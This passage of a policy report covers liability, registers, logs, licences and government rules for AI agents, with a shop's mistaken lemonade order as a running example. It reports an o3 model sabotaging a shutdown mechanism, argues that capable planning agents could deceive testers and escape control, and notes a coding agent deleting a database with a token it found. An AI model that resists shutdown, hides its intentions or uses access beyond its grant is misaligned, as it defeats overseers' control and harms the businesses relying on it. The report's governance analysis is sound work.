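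In the United States, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson made similar points on 25 September 2026. He argued that people don't wonder how to deal with a tool that has merely followed someone's instructions. According to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, he thought the US should use existing legal tools, and his power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers. He also said audit trails had shown that supposedly uncontrollable systems were carrying out instructions.

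Ferguson's conference remarks don't bind the FTC, and they leave open who counts as having instructed an agent. CNA took him to mean developers, while Hennis argues that Ferguson's logic points to whoever gave the instruction, often the deployer's own staff. Asking who instructed the agent works badly when several companies shaped its behavior. In the allergy case, the shop set the goal, the builder wrote the standing instructions and the developer trained the model, but none of them told the agent to ignore the allergy. A court has much more basis for assigning liability if it asks who supplied a defective product or took too little care.

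Ferguson's record suggests that he would hesitate to blame a developer for its customers' conduct. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that in 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. Ferguson objected to holding a company liable because other people might use its general tool deceptively. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order once he was in charge. It has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised a task and within what limits to withstand FTC scrutiny.

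The European Commission proposed consumer rules specifically for AI agents on 11 November 2026. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 26 of the proposal, which would cover companies that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts for them. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. If the provider is paid to propose a purchase or has a conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get confirmation, whatever the consumer had chosen. The rules would apply a year after the final law enters into force. They wouldn't protect the shopkeeper with the unwanted lemonade, because she bought it for her business.

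### Builders that can't pay

Liability prevents accidents only if the company expects to pay for them. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million in harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year. If the company that built it has $2 million in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is only 1% of $2 million, or $20,000 a year. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

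Now suppose an approval step that costs $100,000 a year would halve the risk.

| | Without the approval step | With the approval step | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 1% | 0.5% | |
| Expected harm | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Builder's expected liability | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The step's benefit to society clearly exceeds its cost, but it would save the builder only a tenth of that cost in liability. The builder would need at least $20 million in assets before liability alone justified the expense. It might still take the step to protect its reputation or satisfy a demanding customer.

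Insurance could correct this. A policy covering the whole $50 million would cost at least $500,000 a year. If an insurer could verify the approval step, it could cut the premium by $250,000, and the builder would gain by spending $100,000 on that step. But a company with $2 million has no reason to spend a quarter of it each year on insurance that mostly protects other people, so someone would have to require the insurance, which the EU directive does not do.

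Compulsory cover would also put some builders out of business. That is the right result if an agent's benefits are smaller than the harm it risks, but insurers could also drive out builders of worthwhile agents by overcharging because they have so little data. Insurers have reason to be cautious, since one bad model update could make thousands of agents fail in the same week. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover, so a small builder may wrongly believe it is insured.

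The alternative is to make the model developer pay what the builder can't. In the example, this would give the developer an expected liability of $480,000, or 1% of the remaining $48 million. The developer would have a strong reason to insist on the approval step, charge risky builders more or refuse to serve them. Developers also know more than their customers about how their models fail, and can spread the cost over all the builders they supply. Contractual indemnities from builders wouldn't remove this incentive, because the builder in the example could still pay only $2 million of the $50 million loss.

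However, the developer can't see most of what makes one builder riskier than another. It might respond by refusing small companies or by demanding records of everything their agents do. Builders might also take less care if they knew that a richer company would pay. Developers of open-weight models couldn't charge or refuse anyone. *Data Security Council unveils India-specific agentic AI liability guide* (Das, 2026) describes a guide from the Data Security Council of India, an industry body. In the guide, the Council observes that companies that host and control their own AI concentrate liability on themselves. It also rejects treating liability as an either/or choice between the user and the companies upstream.

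A reasonable compromise would be to make developers that rent out models cover unpaid claims only for deaths, injuries and very large losses, and only when they knew or should have known that the builder lacked basic safeguards. This would give them a reason to check their riskiest customers without having to monitor low-risk uses such as lemonade orders. The EU directive doesn't go this far, because it makes the developer liable only if the model itself is defective. If the ten-person company's scaffolding dropped the allergy note and the company is now bankrupt, the customer can't recover damages from the developer under the directive and will probably have to sue the shop.

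## Proposals to register, log and license agents

A customer harmed by an agent has to find the company behind it before she can sue, and needs to know what the agent did to prove much. Researchers have proposed registers to identify the company and activity logs to record the agent's actions. Some would also require licenses for certain agents before they run, or ban them. Singapore has issued guidance specifically for agents and the European Commission has proposed a consumer rule for them, but neither is binding on the companies that build agents yet.

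### Identifiers and owners

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed attaching an identifier to an agent's significant actions, such as purchases. The identifier could link to an "agent card" describing the underlying model, the specific running agent and its tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible. The duty would fall on whoever runs the agent or its model for users, which could be the ten-person company or the developer whose model it rents.

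Different parties would see different parts of the card. A wholesaler might learn only that an agent placed the order, while a regulator investigating a scam could see the full card. Chan and colleagues do not propose fining companies that leave out identifiers, but banks and websites could refuse to deal with those companies' agents.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to link an agent to its owner without publishing the owner's name. A trusted intermediary would verify the person or company and reveal the identity only when someone had good reason to ask, for example after an accident. Each running agent's identifier could also be linked to any sub-agents it created, which would help investigators if an agent split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. OAuth tokens can't do the same, because each works with only one service.

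The identifier could also carry certificates, for example about which tools the agent can use or how often a person reviews its work. Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers can fail badly. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often did none of the checks it claimed, and one study found that the websites it certified were less trustworthy than those it didn't. A register of agents could similarly mislead people if it published builders' safety claims without checking them. The 2025 paper leaves open whether there should be a register.

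### A compulsory register

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose compulsory registration. They want the law to establish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links an agent's action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise it directly. A new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, would provide both. An A-corp would be owned by humans and run by AI systems, and could hold property, make contracts and be sued.

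Suppose the stock-ordering agent worked through an A-corp:

1. The ten-person company forms the A-corp and discloses who owns it.
2. A national register stores the A-corp's public keys and the limits on each key, such as orders of up to €300 from drinks wholesalers until the end of the year.
3. The agent signs an order. The wholesaler checks the signature and the limits against the register, which Arbel and colleagues expect to take 100 to 300 milliseconds.
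4. The wholesaler accepts an order within the limits. An order for €1,200 fails the check, much as a card payment above the cardholder's limit does.

A weekly limit would be harder to enforce, because three wholesalers could each accept a €280 order in the same week. The register would need to keep a running total, and would then hold a record of the shop's spending.

Under a proposal by Arbel and colleagues, agents that take economically significant actions would have to present credentials, and businesses would have to check them. They suggest joint liability for businesses that don't check, exclusion from the financial system for unregistered agents, and civil and criminal penalties for false credentials. They also describe a lighter version limited to areas such as finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving.

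They doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, so she had no chance to demand a credential. Some buyers and sellers prefer anonymity, and a business that never checks for credentials can claim it didn't know.

The proposal is less clear about privacy. Arbel and colleagues compare the credential to a payment card, which shows the merchant that the card is valid while the bank keeps the record of who holds it. But they also want A-corps to disclose their owners and publicly record any change of ownership. A credential that omits the owner's name does little to protect privacy if anyone can look up the owner.

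Thick identity rests on a more speculative argument. Arbel and colleagues think that penalizing the wrong AI system would fail to deter the one responsible, just as punishing one identical twin for what the other does gives the guilty twin no reason to stop. They expect an AI system running an A-corp to avoid harm that leads to damages, because it would need the A-corp's money to buy computing power. It would also share control only with systems that had similar goals, and A-corps that chose badly would eventually run out of money. This is a prediction about how future entities would compete, and it is not based on experience with real A-corps.

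It also brings back the problem of builders that can't pay. An A-corp with $2 million in assets would have as little reason to prevent a $50 million accident as the builder in the earlier example. Its owners would be responsible only where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, and they could give the A-corp even less money. Arbel and colleagues expect trading partners to avoid poorly funded A-corps, but that doesn't help the pedestrian, who isn't a trading partner. A compulsory register would need to come with compulsory insurance or minimum capital.

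*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering them all. An authority puts a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where a suspicious agent will read it. The company that supplies the agent then searches its traffic for the text and finds the account. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to remove them. For hostile users, the researchers built canaries that survive paraphrasing and that can't be filtered out without making the agent worse at its task. This method exposes far less about ordinary users than a register does, but it doesn't work for an open-weight model running on its owner's computer, because no supplier has traffic to search.

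### Activity logs

A register can lead an investigator to an agent's builder, but it doesn't show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that both the company running an agent and the providers of its tools keep records of selected inputs and outputs. The detail would rise with the risk, from summaries for ordinary agents to a complete record in dangerous settings. Some logs would have to be kept after the agent stops running, because the harm may appear later or the user may start a new agent with the same memory.

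EU law will require automatic logs only for high-risk systems, so the ten-person company doesn't have to keep the entry below. The entry records the mistaken lemonade order described earlier. The shop needed 50 bottles, and the wholesaler sells them in cases of 25.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 02:14:09 | Was anyone likely to be watching? |
| Agent | Copy 7f3a, working for shop 112, not started by another agent | Whose agent placed the order? |
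| Versions | Model of 18 November, scaffolding 3.2, instructions 14 | Had anything changed since the last correct order? |
| Limit | €300 a week, in the instructions only | Did ordinary software enforce the limit? |
| Text read | Stock note: "lemonade, 50 short". Wholesaler's page: case of 25 bottles, €24 | Was the information wrong, or did the agent misread it? |
| Action | Order 50 cases for €1,200 | What did the agent request? |
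| Approval | Not required, not given | Did the shopkeeper agree to this order? |
| Result | Wholesaler accepted the order | Did the wholesaler change anything? |
| Memory | Saved "usual lemonade order: 50 cases" | Could it happen again? |

With this entry, the shopkeeper has a reasonable case against the builder, because the wholesaler's page was correct and the builder's software let through an order at four times the limit. The builder can reply that the shop's stock note left out the unit. Without the entry, the builder could blame a web page that may have changed since. The builder can also see from the last row that the agent's memory needs correcting before next week.

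The entry doesn't show why the model chose cases over bottles. Adding the model's own explanation wouldn't settle this because, as Reed and colleagues point out, a language model will produce a plausible account that may not be true. The entry also can't be assumed accurate, since the builder could edit it after the accident. The wholesaler's records would reveal a false quantity but not a false approval. To make such edits detectable, the builder could send a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log to an independent company.

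Chan and colleagues would restrict who can read logs. Researchers might get only statistics, or records without names. An investigator could see a particular user's records after showing a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. Chan and colleagues don't set a penalty for failing to keep logs, but suggest that courts could consider compliance when deciding the liability of people who run their own agents. Lawmakers could extend this approach to companies that build agents, so that a company without logs would be in a weaker position in court.

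People read logs after the harm, which two groups of legal scholars think is too late for agents. Reed and colleagues argue that retrospective supervision becomes ineffective once a company relies on autonomous AI, and that regulation needs to become active instead of reactive. Gardhouse and colleagues find that occasional oversight doesn't equip regulators to intervene in what agents do. Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper partly addresses this with automated monitoring that pauses an unusual purchase until the user confirms it. The monitor wouldn't need to store anything, and it would have saved the shop €1,152. Such tools are still less developed than those for identifying agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports growing agreement on identity credentials but less mature methods for detecting and remedying harm.

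### Licences and bans

A licence would let an authority refuse an agent before it acts. The strictest proposal of this kind, in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), amounts to a ban on long-term planning agents, which choose the actions they expect to best serve a goal over a long period. Such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if doing so helps it reach the goal. Cohen and colleagues argue that testing is unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. A licensing authority that relied on tests might therefore approve the agents it should refuse.

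Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build such agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting. These duties would fall on developers of very advanced systems, so the ten-person company would notice them only if its supplier could no longer offer a particular model.

The proposal depends on whether tests fail to detect dangerous agents. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs, so tests can catch some dangerous behaviour. But Cohen and colleagues worry about more capable agents, and one that hid its intentions would have passed the same test. Good test results therefore can't refute their argument, and for the same reason it is hard to say when a ban should end.

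"Sufficiently capable" also needs a measure. Training compute would again leave out the effect of scaffolding. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which would cover a builder that removed the approval steps around a rented model. But the length of a sequence is a poor measure of the stakes, since an agent can harmlessly read 500 price pages on its own or delete a company's database with a single command.

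Governments already license some technologies by use. Reed and colleagues cite the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which provides for certifying self-driving vehicles and their operators and includes what is effectively a driving test. Such a test is practical because driving is one activity with well-known dangers, but nobody could write an equivalent for an assistant that might do any office task.

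A licence could instead depend on the agent's permissions, such as spending above a certain amount or controlling industrial equipment. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the related possibility of requiring agents to work only through approved protocols or platforms, and asks whether public or private bodies should do the licensing. The table shows which agents each trigger would probably cover.

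| Agent | Advanced planning ability | Listed use | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-ordering agent with a €300 card limit | No | No | No |
| The same agent with full access to the shop's bank account | No | No | Yes |
| Recruitment agent | No | Yes | Only if access to applicants' data counts |
| Agent controlling pumps at water plants | Only if its model is advanced enough | Yes | Yes |
| Very capable planning agent inside a developer's laboratory | Yes | No | Depends on its tools |

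A licence based on an agent's permissions would reflect the builder's own decisions most closely, and the builder could apply without knowing how much compute went into the model. The authority could license the company once for each level of permission, so that the company could update its software without applying again. A bank could help enforce the rule by refusing large payments from an unlicensed agent.

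But an agent can acquire permissions nobody meant to give it. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it found in an unrelated file, and no licence application would have listed that token. A builder could also split permissions among several agents to stay below the threshold, so the authority would have to assess connected agents together.

### What governments have adopted or proposed

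Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI*, it is meant for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Under the framework, these organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and access to tools, decide where a person must approve its actions, test it and keep monitoring it. They should also make people meaningfully accountable and train users. If the ten-person company had followed the framework, it would probably have required a person's approval for an order of 50 cases.

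Mayer Brown's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026) lists the parts of an agent as its model, instructions, memory, planning and tools. This definition includes most of the scaffolding that the frontier-model laws leave out. However, the framework is voluntary, according to K&L Gates' *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI (2026)*, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

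Singapore may become stricter. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported in October that the government was considering further measures, though it knew of no cyberattack on its agencies by an unsupervised agent. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) quotes the minister, Josephine Teo, calling for a "risk-based and multi-layered approach". In November, an MP raised in Parliament the idea of a national digital identity infrastructure. According to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026), the government replied that it was developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and other countries.

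The country's financial regulator has published a more concrete design with banks and technology firms. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes checkpoints that verify and record each proposed action before the agent carries it out, to keep the agent within a preset mandate and risk limits. Companies have tested the design in payments, wealth management and compliance work. Because the checks happen before the agent acts, they can prevent harm as well as log it, but the design is still a proposal in a white paper.

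Article 26 of the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would set binding rules for consumers' purchasing agents. William Fry notes that consumers could choose which contracts need their confirmation, using their own criteria, such as a maximum price, and could change their choice at any time. Before a consumer confirms a contract, the agent would have to show her the key information about it. In widespread cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

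The rule requiring confirmation when the provider has a conflict of interest could have odd results. A supermarket always has an interest in selling its own products, so its assistant might never be allowed to buy them without asking, however much the consumer trusts it. An independent agent funded by subscriptions could buy the same products without confirmation.

The proposal would still leave national law to decide who pays when an agent misreads an instruction. Its ban on manipulative interfaces protects consumers, but it is unclear whether the ban would stop a merchant from hiding instructions to agents on a product page. Merchants couldn't force consumers to use agents, but they wouldn't have to admit agents either, so Amazon could keep blocking Muse. If a builder were held liable for an unfair practice that its model supplier had contributed to, Article 36 would let the builder recover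 money from the supplier.

China and South Korea have binding AI rules that cover more than agents. Since March 2022, China has required companies to file details of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. This is a precedent for a government register, though it covers services rather than individual agents. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places its heavier duties on "high-impact" uses such as healthcare and hiring.

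| Measure | Status | Who it covers | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's agent framework | Guidance | Organisations that deploy agents | Limits, approval, testing, monitoring |
| Singapore's financial checkpoints | Industry proposal | Financial firms | Check and record each action before it happens |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | Proposed law | Traders offering consumers purchasing agents | Choice of confirmation, disclosure of conflicts |
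| China's algorithm filing | Binding | Services with influential recommendation algorithms | Filing with the authorities |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding | AI businesses | Heavier duties for high-impact uses |

### Definitions, copies and non-compliance

All these schemes have to define an agent, and people disagree about the definition. The Digital Fairness Act covers any software that can take actions with legal effects for its user without human intervention, which could include a ten-line script that reorders printer ink. A narrower definition based on autonomy would tempt builders to add an approval button that users click without reading. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by attaching duties to actions, such as concluding a contract, instead of to agents. The printer script would then be subject to the same duties as a sophisticated agent, which would be reasonable if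 the duty were to include a confirmation setting but excessive if it were to obtain a licence.

Agents are also hard to count. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to speed up her home internet. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults models from several other companies, and together they connect her network through a defence contractor's. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist. An agent may also have all its parts replaced over time, and researchers can't reliably read a model's goals from its parameters.

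To find a responsible person, investigators don't need to settle how many agents there were. All 17 copies can use keys that lead to the same owner, and software can assign each copy an identifier when it starts, as an operating system does for running programs. The count matters only if the law penalises agents themselves, which is a good reason to begin with thin identity and postpone the rest.

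Surveillance is a more serious objection. Once an agent handles someone's shopping, email and medical appointments, its log records much of their private life. Governments could demand these logs and criminals could steal them. Identifiers could also help an attacker learn which services a valuable agent uses and plant malicious instructions there. Companies could keep logs themselves, delete them after a fixed period and release them only for a specific investigation. Lawmakers could also exempt personal uses and require logs only from businesses. This would lose some evidence, but a log of a business's drinks orders would do far less damage if stolen than a log containing someone's medical history.

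Storage would be the smallest cost for small firms. The busy agent described earlier, which processes 10 million tokens a day, would produce about 40 megabytes of text daily at four bytes per token, or 15 gigabytes a year, which fits on a phone. Securing the records and answering requests for them would take more work. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues recommend open-source tools and cite Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that made secure web connections much more common by issuing free certificates automatically. Licences would be harder to make cheap because someone has to assess each application. If websites accepted only agents from a few certified companies, small builders could lose their customers even without a legal ban.

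Criminals won't register, but Arbel and colleagues argue that they would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer registered customers whose contracts they could enforce. This might restrain a very large operation, but an ordinary agent needs only a few chips or a stolen account. A bank that must check credentials can stop some payments if it can tell that an agent is making them. There is no similar opportunity to stop a break-in, because an agent attacking a network doesn't place an order that someone could refuse.
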